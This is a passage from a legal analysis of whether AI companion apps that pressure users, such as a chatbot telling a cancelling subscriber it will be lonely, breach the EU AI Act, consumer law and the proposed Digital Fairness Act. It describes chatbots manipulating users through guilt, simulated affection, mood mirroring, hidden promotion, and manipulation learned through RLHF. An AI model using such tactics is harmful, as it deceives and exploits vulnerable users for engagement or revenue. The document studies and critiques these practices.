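The duty also lasts for the life of the product. A company that released a harmless companion could later break the law with an update that makes it clingier. The Commission expects providers, including those of general-purpose chatbots, to build in safeguards before release.

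The AI Act exempts research and development before release, so a company may experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could hardly claim it for testing ten goodbye messages on paying customers to see which kept them longest.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

Subliminal techniques influence people below the level of awareness. The European Commission's examples are mostly sensory, such as images that flash by too quickly to register. A text chat seldom works that way, since the user can see every word. One example is altering a user's sense of time in a way that causes impatience and dependence. That might describe an app that makes users lose track of time, but it doesn't describe a plea they can read on the screen.

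Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, control or alter a person's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, which a chatbot that remembers conversations can do easily. The ban also protects people who notice the influence but cannot resist it. This matters for companions because most adult users know they are talking to software.

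Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission applies "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques and lists deceptive ones separately, although the English text of the Act allows either reading. On the Commission's reading, Lena may not need to prove any purpose. The statement that the app will be lonely is a claim about an inner state, and the company presumably has no evidence for it. The company would answer that no reasonable adult takes the statement literally.

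Ordinary errors by a language model may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about them and built in safeguards. The Commission limits this exception to systems that are not meant for, or used in, sensitive contexts such as health. Character.AI's "therapist", which told a tester that it specialised in domestic violence, would be hard to fit into it.

An assessor can also consider a chatbot's techniques together. The Commission expects manipulation and deception to reinforce each other, since people are less likely to question what a system tells them once it has engaged their emotions. For example, mirroring a user's emotions for weeks may look harmless on its own but still help explain why the user gives in to the chatbot's plea.

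### Manipulation that nobody intended

The ban can apply even if the provider does not intend harm. In paragraph 69, the European Commission also applies it to systems that manipulate people without any human wanting them to. It describes two ways a model can learn to do this in training.

A chatbot can produce a guilt-inducing goodbye by imitating manipulative passages in its training data, just as imitation can produce an unplanned "I missed you".

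The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the chatbot on people's ratings and also strengthens affective mirroring. Developers typically train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly with that model. This rewards whatever people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. If displays of hurt feelings raise the score, the chatbot will produce more of them, even though nobody asked for them. A company that rewarded long sessions or renewals would encourage such behaviour more directly.

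Under this reading, the word "purposefully" limits the ban less. The Commission justifies this by pointing out that the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives, so a manipulative aim can belong to the system and not to a person. The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes that the ban does not require an intention to manipulate. It points out that the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour, and that legislators later added systems that merely have this effect.

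That addition doesn't quite settle the matter. In the enacted sentence, "effect" refers to the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" describes the technique. A court could therefore require the technique to be deliberate even if its effect on users need not be. Since the Commission asks for a narrow reading, this is a real risk for a complainant who can't show that anyone designed the plea. The risk is smaller if the company read complaints about such messages and didn't change the model.

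Incidental manipulation is outside the ban unless significant harm is reasonably likely and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent or reduce it. The Commission mentions clear information about what the system can and cannot do, controls for the user, testing before release, compliance with other laws and good industry practice. For a companion, that would mean something like testing its replies to thousands of goodbyes, training the model not to claim that it will suffer, and keeping the cancellation screen neutral.

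In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to users' goodbyes too often on PolyBuzz for them to be plausibly incidental. They found none on Flourish, which makes it hard for a competitor to argue that such replies are technically unavoidable.

### Material distortion

The European Commission requires a substantial effect on a person's ability to decide freely. An informed decision involves knowing the options, their risks and benefits and, where relevant, how the AI system may affect the person's behaviour. This last condition is hard to meet with AI companions, because someone who subscribes to have a friend to talk to has little idea how six weeks of nightly conversation will affect the way she spends her evenings.

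The Commission borrows much of the test from consumer law. Nobody has to prove that the technique changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to. An authority normally considers an average member of the group that the system affects, but it can consider a specific individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. This could apply to a companion that remembers what its user confides.

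The choice could determine the outcome of a case. The needy message in De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment put off the average reader, but it might still work on Lena.

Two of the Commission's examples illustrate the difference between having the objective of distorting behaviour and having that effect. A chatbot that exploits users' emotional dependency in advertisements to push them into seriously harmful purchases has the objective. A well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise without rest or water has the effect, even though its provider wanted them to be healthy.

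The effect doesn't have to have appeared yet, but scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life impact must give sufficient indication that it is likely. The Commission adds that it doesn't matter when the harm occurs, and mentions addiction-like behaviour. A company therefore can't defend a new companion just by showing that nobody depends on it yet.

### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act doesn't define "significant" harm, so the European Commission derives five considerations from other EU laws. The two judgments it cites concern protected natural habitats, which suggests there is little case law on psychological harm.

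- **Severity:** how bad the harm is, with objective and observable effects, and whether several kinds of harm combine.
- **Context and cumulative effects:** the existing state of affairs, and what many separate actions add up to.
- **Scale and intensity:** how strong the effects are and how many people they reach.
- **Vulnerability:** whether the people affected are more easily harmed, as children, older people and disabled people may be.
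- **Duration and reversibility:** whether the harm lasts. Short-term, reversible effects may count for less unless they occur often.

The Commission does not assign weights to these factors. An emotional dependence that fades a month after the user deletes the app would count for little under the last factor, but disturbed sleep several times a week could still count because of its frequency.

The guidelines contain two examples of companions, one on each side of the line, along with other systems that fall below the threshold.

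| Example | What the system does | The Commission's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app (paragraph 88) | Uses human-like features and emotional cues, makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour | Potentially significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour or danger to others |
| Companion system (paragraph 134) | Uses human-like features and emotional technology to be more appealing, and succeeds in engaging users more | Outside the ban if it does not otherwise manipulate or deceive in a way likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency |
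| Stop-smoking chatbot (paragraph 134) | Steers users subliminally towards giving up | Outside the ban, since the health benefits outweigh temporary discomfort |
| Music service (paragraph 134) | Infers the listener's mood and plays matching songs, but avoids too many depressive ones | Outside the ban |
| Phishing exercise (paragraph 134) | Deceives trainees to teach them about security | Outside the ban, since the deception is temporary and useful |

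The two companions could be the same product on the day of release. Both seem human and work on the user's emotions. They differ in dependence and its consequences, which are simply assumed to be unlikely in the second example. A provider can learn from that example that a harmless companion is lawful, but gets little help in establishing whether a given companion is harmless.

The Commission is also inconsistent about whether dependence is itself a harm. In the first example, dependence leads to harm, while the second lists it alongside serious harms as something that must not be likely. In a passage on children, the Commission counts dependency on a service among the psychological harms. A complainant can reasonably rely on this, although a narrow reading would require some damage beyond the dependence itself.

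The music service may be the most useful comparison for affective mirroring. Like a companion, it matches the user's mood, but it has a limit that stops it from reinforcing the listener's sadness. A companion without such a limit lacks the feature that reassured the Commission.

Causation depends partly on what the provider could have foreseen. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life that the provider doesn't know about and that make her depressed. Companion providers would find it hard to rely on this exclusion, because their products invite users to talk about their private lives and keep a record of what they say.

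### Lawful persuasion and simulated affection

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about what the system aims to do and how it works. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and tends to benefit the manipulator to the other person's detriment. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a user's free and informed agreement to a technique can count in the company's favour.

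The Commission contrasts two systems that read customers' emotions. One does so with their knowledge to give them better support, which is persuasion. The other does so secretly to offer a higher price when the customer is most likely to buy, which is manipulation. Replika's upgrade offers at intimate moments could be closer to either example, depending on what triggers the offers.

Affective mirroring could probably meet this standard. The company would have to tell users that replies follow their mood, that this makes people feel understood and keeps them talking, and that users can switch the mirroring off. None of this is technically difficult. A marketing department would want to omit that mirroring keeps people talking, but without that information the company has not explained what the system is for.

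Simulated affection is harder to defend because it can mislead. Someone who sets up a romantic role play has chosen a fiction, so "I missed you" misleads her about as much as a line in a play would. But when she tries to cancel her subscription, she is making a decision about money, and the app presents a simulated feeling as a reason to keep paying. Explaining how the system works doesn't make that reason true. An honest version would have to add that the message is meant to keep her subscribed, which would presumably make it ineffective.

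A message that does not qualify as lawful persuasion is prohibited only if it also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

### The manipulation gap and the danger of mirrors

Most critics think the ban covers too little. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, calls this shortfall the "AI manipulation gap". She argues that EU law relies on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will, and so misses a wide range of manipulative practices. She wants broader readings of "subliminal" and "purposeful", and uses AI companions as a case study of the harm the gaps cause.

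The European Commission's guidelines answer part of this objection. They do not require human intent, and they protect people who notice the influence but can't resist it. They also cite a 2024 judgment, *Compass Banca*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

The Commission's definition of "subliminal" is broader than its examples. It includes influence that works in ways, or has effects, that a person is unaware of. Taken literally, that would cover mirroring for most users. A court that reads the ban narrowly would probably stay closer to examples such as flashing images.

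Boine's deeper point still holds. The test compares what a person did with what she would have decided freely, and that comparison is difficult when the app has been shaping her wishes for months. The guidelines narrow the gap, but mostly through an interpretation that no court has to follow.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) describes a slow harm he calls the "danger of mirrors". A user writes something gloomy, the chatbot reflects the gloom, and the user feels it has been confirmed and returns with more. Over weeks, months or years, conversations that each seem insignificant could worsen the user's mental health.

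Chatbots have used crude mirroring from the start. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, turned part of a user's statement into its reply. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent this kind. In its guidelines, the Commission also counts cumulative effects when assessing harm, and recognises that psychological harm can build up unnoticed. But the test requires material distortion before harm is considered, and there the Commission excludes minor influences without saying whether many of them can add up to a substantial one. They probably should, since the ban concerns a system that deploys techniques rather than a single message, but no court has yet accepted this.

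Evidence is the other obstacle. Several of the cases Krook collects are acute. One chatbot encouraged a Belgian man to kill himself, and another reassured a British man who planned to kill the queen. These cases clearly involve significant harm, so they don't test the argument about slow harm. A provider could also cite the trials lasting several weeks, which found no clear average harm from companion-like design, as evidence that harm was not reasonably likely.

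Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. The ban gives no method, but its test is what the provider could reasonably have foreseen, so choosing not to look for harm does not help a company.

BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which also contains the three-persona test, makes the boldest claim, arguing that AI companions breach Article 5(1)(a) through their design and functions. The guidelines don't support this as a general claim, because they describe a lawful human-like companion and require a case-by-case assessment. The report's own summary is more cautious. It says the article applies to companions only to a limited extent, partly because the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. But the Commission expressly includes psychological harm, as the report later recognises, so if such harm is excluded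 in practice, it is because it is difficult to prove.

BEUC has a stronger case when it objects that the line between the Commission's two companions permits manipulation up to a certain level. The Commission openly acknowledges this and leaves manipulation below that level to other EU laws. The legislature could have omitted the harm threshold. The new ban on sexual imagery, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), has none and depends instead on lack of consent. BEUC also wants the Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency without requiring physical harm. The current text doesn't require physical harm either, but an explicit rule would spare complainants from having to argue that dependence is enough.

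### Lena's renewal

The first condition holds, because the company supplies the app in the EU under its own brand.

The plea probably counts as a technique because it responds to an attempt to cancel, uses guilt and attributes a feeling to software. If the model generated the plea, the company would need to show both that it was incidental and that the company had taken suitable measures.

If an employee wrote the sentence on the cancellation screen, that would largely settle the question of purpose. But the ban concerns techniques that an AI system deploys, so the company could argue that a fixed sentence is ordinary software. Lena's best reply is that the screen belongs to the same product and exploits a relationship that the model created.

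Material distortion is doubtful. Lena knew the price and, as far as the facts show, knew that she was dealing with a machine. In her favour, she had already decided to cancel and changed her mind after the message. An authority may also consider her own situation because the app is so personalised. But the message was one visible sentence, and she has to show that it substantially reduced her ability to decide, not just that it influenced her.

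The present facts do not establish significant harm. Seventy euros is not a significant financial loss for someone who, as far as anyone knows, isn't poor. Her bereavement makes psychological harm more likely, and any harm from her nightly use counts cumulatively. The Commission also accepts that point (a) can cover the exploitation of loneliness, even though point (b) does not. But she has no diagnosis, there is no record that her panic attacks have worsened, and she may well be able to repair the friendship. She could argue that serious harm is reasonably likely if she continues, but she would need evidence that people in her position tend to deteriorate, and the trials don't provide it.

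Causation is a separate problem. The plea is the technique she can document best, but it came after she had begun spending two hours a night on the app and had stopped seeing her friend, so it caused neither. It may have caused the €70 renewal. Her isolation is the more serious harm, but if the app contributed to it, the likely causes are weeks of mirroring and constant availability, which are much harder to classify as manipulative techniques.

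An authority can consider more than Lena's case, because the ban applies to the system and covers harm to other people. If the company's records showed that thousands of customers received the plea and that many later became seriously unwell, her mild case would matter much less.

In a variation on this case, Lena develops severe depression after renewing. It keeps her off work for four months, and her psychiatrist attributes it largely to her continued nightly use of the app. The harm is now severe, observable and long-lasting. The plea also contributed to it, because without the renewal she would have left the app before she became ill. The company would blame her grief and say that it could not have foreseen the illness, but it had her messages about panic attacks and a record of her hours on the app. An authority would have a serious case to investigate, but it would still have to establish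 material distortion, because the severity of the harm is not evidence of how freely she chose to renew.

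## Deciding whether a chatbot's sales pressure is unfair under consumer law

Lena's €70 renewal is probably too small a matter for the AI Act's ban on manipulation, but consumer law routinely deals with such sums. Under the UCPD, an authority can act against a practice even if it costs each customer very little and harms nobody's health. The directive is narrower than the AI Act in that it covers only what a trader does in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and most of its tests require a likely effect on a transactional decision.

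Intent matters much less under consumer law than under the AI Act. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and he ended up owing more than he expected. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was an honest mistake and affected only one person. Lena's company therefore gains little by showing that the model, rather than an employee, produced the line about loneliness.

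### The order of the tests

An assessor starts with the blacklist in the directive's Annex I, which names several dozen practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Nobody has to show how consumers reacted to a listed practice. For example, a companion app breaks the law if it tries to get a user to decide at once by falsely claiming that a discount ends at midnight.

A practice that isn't on the list may still be misleading. A trader misleads by giving false information about things such as the product's nature, main features or price, or by presenting true information about them in a way likely to deceive the average consumer. Leaving out important information or hiding the commercial purpose of a message can also mislead. In every case, the practice must be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

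A practice can also be aggressive, even if every word is true. It is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and so change a transactional decision. Ten messages a day to someone who has cancelled could be harassment. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. Relevant circumstances include the timing and persistence of the pressure, obstacles to cancelling, and the use of a serious misfortune that the trader knows about.

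The general clause comes last and applies to practices that the specific rules don't cover. The practice must fall short of professional diligence, which is roughly the skill, care and good faith that consumers can expect from a trader in that field. It must also be likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour materially, a test that the AI Act later adopted. An assessor who has already found a practice misleading can skip this step. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had taken care to secure exclusive hotel bookings, but its advertised claim of exclusivity turned out to be false. The Court held that the agency's care was no defence.

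### Which decisions count

Transactional decisions include decisions not to act, so a user who gives up halfway through a cancellation has made a transactional decision. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court extended the concept to steps directly connected with a purchase, such as entering a shop. Opening a subscription page to see a blurred selfie presumably counts too.

Lena's decision to keep chatting is harder to classify as a transactional decision, because she pays by the year and her bill is the same whether she talks for ten minutes a night or two hours. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD treats continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, which would cover a nightly chat. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and the directive's own definition doesn't mention mere use. A user of a free app can argue that her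 continued use is transactional because the company earns money from her attention. Lena's version of this argument is weaker because she has already paid.

| What the app does | Decision it may affect | Link to a transactional decision under present law |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a paid selfie during a romantic chat | Buying an upgrade | Clear |
| Pleads with a user who is cancelling | Keeping the subscription | Clear |
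| Sends "I miss you" after a day's absence | Opening the app | Arguable, and stronger if the app opens on an offer |
| Answers "goodnight" with "one more thing" | Staying in the chat | Depends mostly on the 2021 guidance |
| Mirrors a user's sadness for weeks | Keeping up a nightly habit | Weak on its own, but relevant to the company's power over her at renewal |

### The average consumer and *Compass Banca*

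The average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average. Judges can use their own judgement about how such a person would react and don't need a survey.

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, November 2024), the Court of Justice considered how rational the average consumer is. An Italian lender had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance and had them sign for both at once. Italy's competition authority considered this aggressive. Part of its reasoning concerned framing, a bias in which how a choice is presented affects the decision. People who see two products offered together may believe that they can't have one without the other. Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect research on the limits of human rationality.

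The Court kept the existing definition, but held that it does not rule out constraints, such as cognitive biases, that impair a person's decisions. It also held that offering the loan and the insurance together is not always unfair. A national court must establish in each case that the bias was likely to distort the behaviour of someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. If an authority finds the practice unfair, it may order the trader to leave a reasonable time between the two signatures, unless a milder measure would work as well.

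An AI companion company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that a circumspect adult is, by definition, immune to guilt or curiosity. The complainant still needs evidence that the message works on ordinary people. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments provide much better evidence of this for the "one more thing" reply than for the "I need you" reply.

### A message composed for one person

The average-consumer test suits an advertisement that thousands of people see. But an AI companion can tell a user, just as she tries to cancel, that it heard her mother's favourite song today and thought of her. No typical consumer receives that message, and if a court removes the personal details to make it typical, it also removes most of what makes it persuasive.

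*UPC Magyarország* shows that the directive covers a practice aimed at one consumer, but it does not settle whose reaction counts in judging whether the practice is unfair. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission accepts that an authority may assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person who received it.

It would be sensible to ask how a reasonably careful person with Lena's history on the app would react. This keeps the test objective, since she could not rely on being unusually gullible, but it takes account of what the company knew and used. The objection that companies cannot predict how each of several million users will respond would be fair for a billboard, but it is much weaker when a company's own software picks a detail from a user's stored history. The company could also avoid the problem by keeping personal history out of sales messages.

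### Advertising that the product cares

Replika has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares". "Cares" can describe the app's attentive replies or an inner state. Consumer law also allows exaggeration that nobody takes literally. Most adults probably don't believe that an app loves them, so the slogan would likely not be unfair on its own.

Specific claims such as "proven to reduce loneliness" are riskier because they are factual, and an authority can require the trader to support them with evidence. Existing research on companions would give mixed support at best. The trader would need results for its own app, over a period similar to the length of the subscriptions it sells.

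The rest of the product affects how a consumer understands the slogan. If the character insists that its feelings are real and the company promises paying users "a deeper bond", the company is selling those feelings as a feature. A court could then treat the slogan as a claim about the product's main characteristics.

This route depends on deception, but many users know they are talking to software and feel guilty anyway. The rules on aggressive practices fit these cases better, because people can be pressured by something they don't believe.

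### Pleas not to cancel

One entry on the blacklist bars a trader from explicitly telling consumers that his job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless they buy. A companion's plea applies much the same emotional pressure, but it appeals to a character's loneliness, not the trader's income. Courts can't extend the list by analogy, so they have to assess the plea under the other tests.

The Court of Justice's judgment in *Orange Polska* (2019) is more useful. A Polish telecoms company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier put pressure on the customer. One of its examples was a courier who says that his employer may give him a bad assessment if the customer doesn't sign. He is using the customer's sympathy rather than a threat, as a chatbot does when it says "I'll be lonely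 without you."

The comparison isn't perfect, because a courier may really get a bad assessment, whereas the company has no basis for saying that its app will suffer. This makes the company's plea less honest, but perhaps also easier to dismiss.

Undue influence also requires the company to have a position of power over the user. The company controls a character that the user confides in, keeps a record of her fears and decides what the character says when she tries to leave. A court could reasonably find that this gives the company such a position, especially if the user has few other people to talk to. That finding would be harder to make if she had only used the chatbot for a two-day free trial.

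Companies can still try to keep their customers. An accurate notice that cancelling will delete saved conversations on a certain date is useful, as is an honest discount, and a single "Are you sure?" is reasonable. The case for unfairness is stronger when the app repeats the request, adds steps, mentions a bereavement or attributes suffering to the character.

### Promotion inside an intimate conversation

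Suppose Lena writes at 3 a.m. about her racing heart, and the character recommends a brand of herbal sleep drops. The maker of the drops pays the app's company for each sale, but the app doesn't disclose this. Lena would read the message as advice from something like a friend.

Existing law already treats hiding a message's commercial intent as misleading if the context doesn't reveal it and the omission is likely to lead to a purchase. The blacklist bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content without requiring proof of such an effect, but that entry refers to "the media", and a private chat hardly qualifies. An authority would therefore have to show the likely effect on the average consumer.

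In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) calls for a clear structural separation between commercial and non-commercial conversation, and for a ban on undisclosed promotion in emotional exchanges. He argues that people who talk to a companion reasonably think they are in a relationship, not a market, and that a sales message that passes for ordinary talk distorts the whole conversation. He applies this argument to paying subscribers too. He concedes that the loss from any one advertisement will look trivial, and bases his case on the combined effect across many users.

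With the separation, an authority would not have to prove that a user would not otherwise have bought the drops. The separation is also technically simple for other companies' products, because the app could show advertisements in a separate, labelled panel and never in the character's voice. A label inside the chat would be weaker, because a user who trusts the character may follow its recommendation even after reading "advertisement".

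The rule is harder to apply to upgrades that companion apps sell for themselves. When SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, the offers that came at intimate moments were already formally separate from the conversation. The rule would need to cover the timing of offers, as well as their wording and position, to have much effect on this practice. It would also have to deal with romantic companions, where the company is selling the intimacy itself.

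### When the Digital Services Act's ban applies

Article 25 of the DSA covers only online platforms, and a private chat may not count as one. Character.AI's public catalogue, where users publish characters they have created, looks more like a platform. Small and micro enterprises are generally exempt from Article 25 even if they run a platform.

Article 25 excludes practices covered by the UCPD or the GDPR, and so excludes most sales pressure on consumers. It still applies to manipulation of other decisions, or of people who are not consumers, such as a professional character designer whom the platform pushes into accepting new terms. Lawyers can argue about whether the UCPD "covers" every commercial practice within its scope or only those it prohibits. If it covers every practice within its scope, Article 25 applies to very little manipulation on companion platforms.

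A broad reading of "transactional decision" leaves less for the Digital Services Act (DSA) to cover. If staying in a chat counts as a transactional decision, then a chatbot's manipulative reply to a user who says "goodnight" falls under consumer law, even on a large platform. An assessor should therefore check the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive first and turn to the DSA for decisions that consumer law does not cover.

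### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the UCPD but carry over its general clause, blacklist and rules on misleading and aggressive practices, replacing 27 sets of national rules. It would also add a chapter on digital fairness, and any breach of that chapter would automatically count as unfair, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out.

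Article 3(3) would make continued use of a service a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of how people already interpret the UCPD. But in early 2025 the Commission was considering "broadening" the definition, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If the change is a broadening, companies in cases under the present directive can argue that continued use doesn't count as a transactional decision until the new law applies.

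Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the DSA's, but the ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, including one offering a stand-alone companion that isn't a platform. An annex would blacklist ten deceptive designs, and the Commission could add more without a new law.

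*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and making it deliberately complicated to refuse. Press reports on a leaked draft, collected in Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), described the first of these as faking a notification that someone has contacted the user. This could matter for AI companions. When a phone displays "Mia is thinking about you", the app has sent a real message, but no one called Mia was thinking about the user. Whether this is a fake notification would depend on the exact wording of the entry on fake notifications and on what the user understands Mia to be.

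Article 12 of the proposal would also forbid advertisements that use profiling based on special category data. If the app chose the sleep drops by profiling Lena from her messages about panic attacks, the advertisement would be unlawful even if it were labelled. The proposed rules on influencers would require each promotional message to include the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". But these rules would apply to traders who use their popularity with an audience, and a chatbot character is not a trader. The Commission could have extended the same duty to characters that recommend products in private chats.

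### Addictive design and the off switch

Article 17 is the closest thing to a rule specifically for chatbots. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. In most cases, companies would have to let users switch such features off. According to Eastmoney, the leaked draft applied this to AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage continued interaction.

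An off switch makes sense for autoplay, since the videos are still there when autoplay is off. In a companion app, the simulated relationship is most of the product, so a user who switches it off is left with a general chatbot she didn't subscribe to. A useful switch would have to turn off the features that prolong use while leaving the relationship in place. A company could let Lena turn off unsolicited messages, pleas to stay when she says goodbye and hints about "one more thing", while keeping the character, its memory and its warm tone.

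The Commission considered having attention-maximising features turned off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this option partly because it worried about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet in the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in.

### Is a conversation an "interface"?

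Article 10 concerns interfaces, but much of a companion's effect on its user comes from what it says. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the new regulation follows that definition, the chat is part of an interface because it is part of the app. The proposal also refers to "operating" an interface, which can naturally include generating replies.

A company would argue that an interface consists of the buttons, menus, defaults and notifications through which people use a service. A chatbot's generated sentences would then be content, like the articles on a newspaper's website. Most of the familiar examples of dark patterns support this reading because they concern how a service presents choices. Whether generated text counts as part of the interface could matter a great deal, since Rauh and colleagues traced more of the anthropomorphic design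 in companion apps to the model's output than to the interface.

The broad reading is more convincing because users operate a companion app through conversation. They can change the character, ask for a picture or say they are leaving, all by typing. The narrow reading would also let companies easily avoid the ban by moving a plea from the cancellation screen into the character's messages. Article 29 of the proposal forbids conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter, which might stop companies from doing this deliberately. It would help less where the model had always produced the plea on its own.

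Even on the narrow reading, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices would still apply to a manipulative conversation, as they do now, but an authority would have to check whether each case meets their conditions. Parliament could settle the question in a few words, for example by stating that an interface includes a conversational system's output.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the proposal mostly welcome the clear bans. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that existing law often already prohibits dark patterns, but that they have spread because regulators had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded fit her argument, since they occurred while the UCPD was in force. Albert, Sax and Helberger, who called for an ambitious act before the Commission published its text, trace manipulative and addictive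 designs to the incentives of businesses that profit from engagement. If they are right, removing one tactic at a time would achieve little.

Sibony and colleagues support the Commission's power to update the blacklist but want that power to cover the whole list, including offline practices. The journalist Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls the general ban in Article 10 ambitious, provided that authorities can enforce it. He is much less happy with Article 17, and fears that its switches could become as tiresome as cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal shares this fear and also raises the legal concern that a company might argue its design can't be manipulative because the user was free to turn it off. The law should expressly exclude that defence. This is particularly important for companions, because their most attached users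 are probably the least likely to look for the switch.

Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that EU law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument has some merit for hidden advertising and for pleas made when a user tries to cancel, but a rule that requires an authority to prove undue influence gives weaker protection than a ban. The German government reportedly doubted that the UCPD needed to become a regulation and would have preferred to amend it.

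ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, disputes the idea of addictive design. Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, says that there is no clinical evidence that the features described this way cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe books and television. The trials of companions give this objection some support. But Article 17 mostly requires a switch, and the case for offering one doesn't depend on users being clinically addicted. The comparison with books also fails for the tactics at issue here, because a book can't detect that a reader is about to stop and produce new text in response.

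The Commission's impact assessment estimates the benefit to consumers at €13.7 billion a year and compliance costs at €678 million a year. The benefit includes the value of lost time, which is hard to price. Both figures cover the whole proposal, so they don't show that the rules on companions in particular would be worth their cost.

### Lena's renewal under present and proposed law

Under the UCPD, Lena's renewal is clearly a transactional decision, and the plea is not on the blacklist. She could claim that the plea misled her, but the claim is weak because an average adult would probably not take it literally.

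Undue influence is her best argument. The app tried to make her feel guilty as she was cancelling, after six weeks in which she had told it about her panic attacks and come to rely on it every night. If she had also told it about her bereavement, the company's software held a record of a serious misfortune. *Orange Polska* supports her on appeals to sympathy, and under *Compass Banca* the company cannot assume that a careful adult would be unmoved. The company would answer that she saw one sentence, that the cancel button worked, and that most people find such messages off-putting.

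The case could go either way, and the outcome would probably depend on the test log. If every customer sees the same plea once, above a working button, a court may well find that it did not significantly impair her freedom of choice. The general clause would not help her then, because even if she cited Flourish to show that a diligent company manages without such pleas, she would still have to show material distortion. If the app repeated the plea or used her bereavement in it, she should probably win. The two hours a night are unlikely to be an unfair practice by themselves under current law, but they are good evidence of the company's power over her.

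The Digital Fairness Act would not apply to a renewal that took place before the Act applied. For a similar renewal afterwards, an authority could rely on Article 10 without having to establish a position of power. It would still have to show that the interface was likely to manipulate consumers or distort their behaviour. A single plea would not be a repeated attempt to reverse her decision, so the blacklist might not cover it. Article 3(3) would let the authority examine the nightly conversations too, including any replies that kept her from going to bed. Article 17 might have given her a setting to control those replies from the first day, but she would have had to look for it before using the app became a habit.

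## Deciding whether a user is legally vulnerable

Lena's consumer claim over her renewal could succeed or fail. It would be stronger if a court assessed the plea's likely effect on recently bereaved people instead of average consumers, and the UCPD allows this for some groups. Vulnerability matters even more under the AI Act, because Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities whether or not the system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique. The two laws differ in whom they count as vulnerable and in the legal consequences of being vulnerable.

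| Provision | Who counts as vulnerable | What the company must have done or known | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People who are vulnerable due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Its system exploits the vulnerability | A ban, if the exploitation materially distorts behaviour and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| UCPD, Article 5(3) | A clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity | It could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on that group | The court judges the practice by the group's average member |
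| GDPR | No definition; the recitals mention vulnerable people, especially children | It must assess serious risks before it processes the data | Stricter duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 5(3) | As in the UCPD, but with "disability" for "infirmity", and with people whose judgment a grave misfortune or circumstance has impaired | Foreseeability again, if that part of the UCPD's test carries over | The same change of benchmark |

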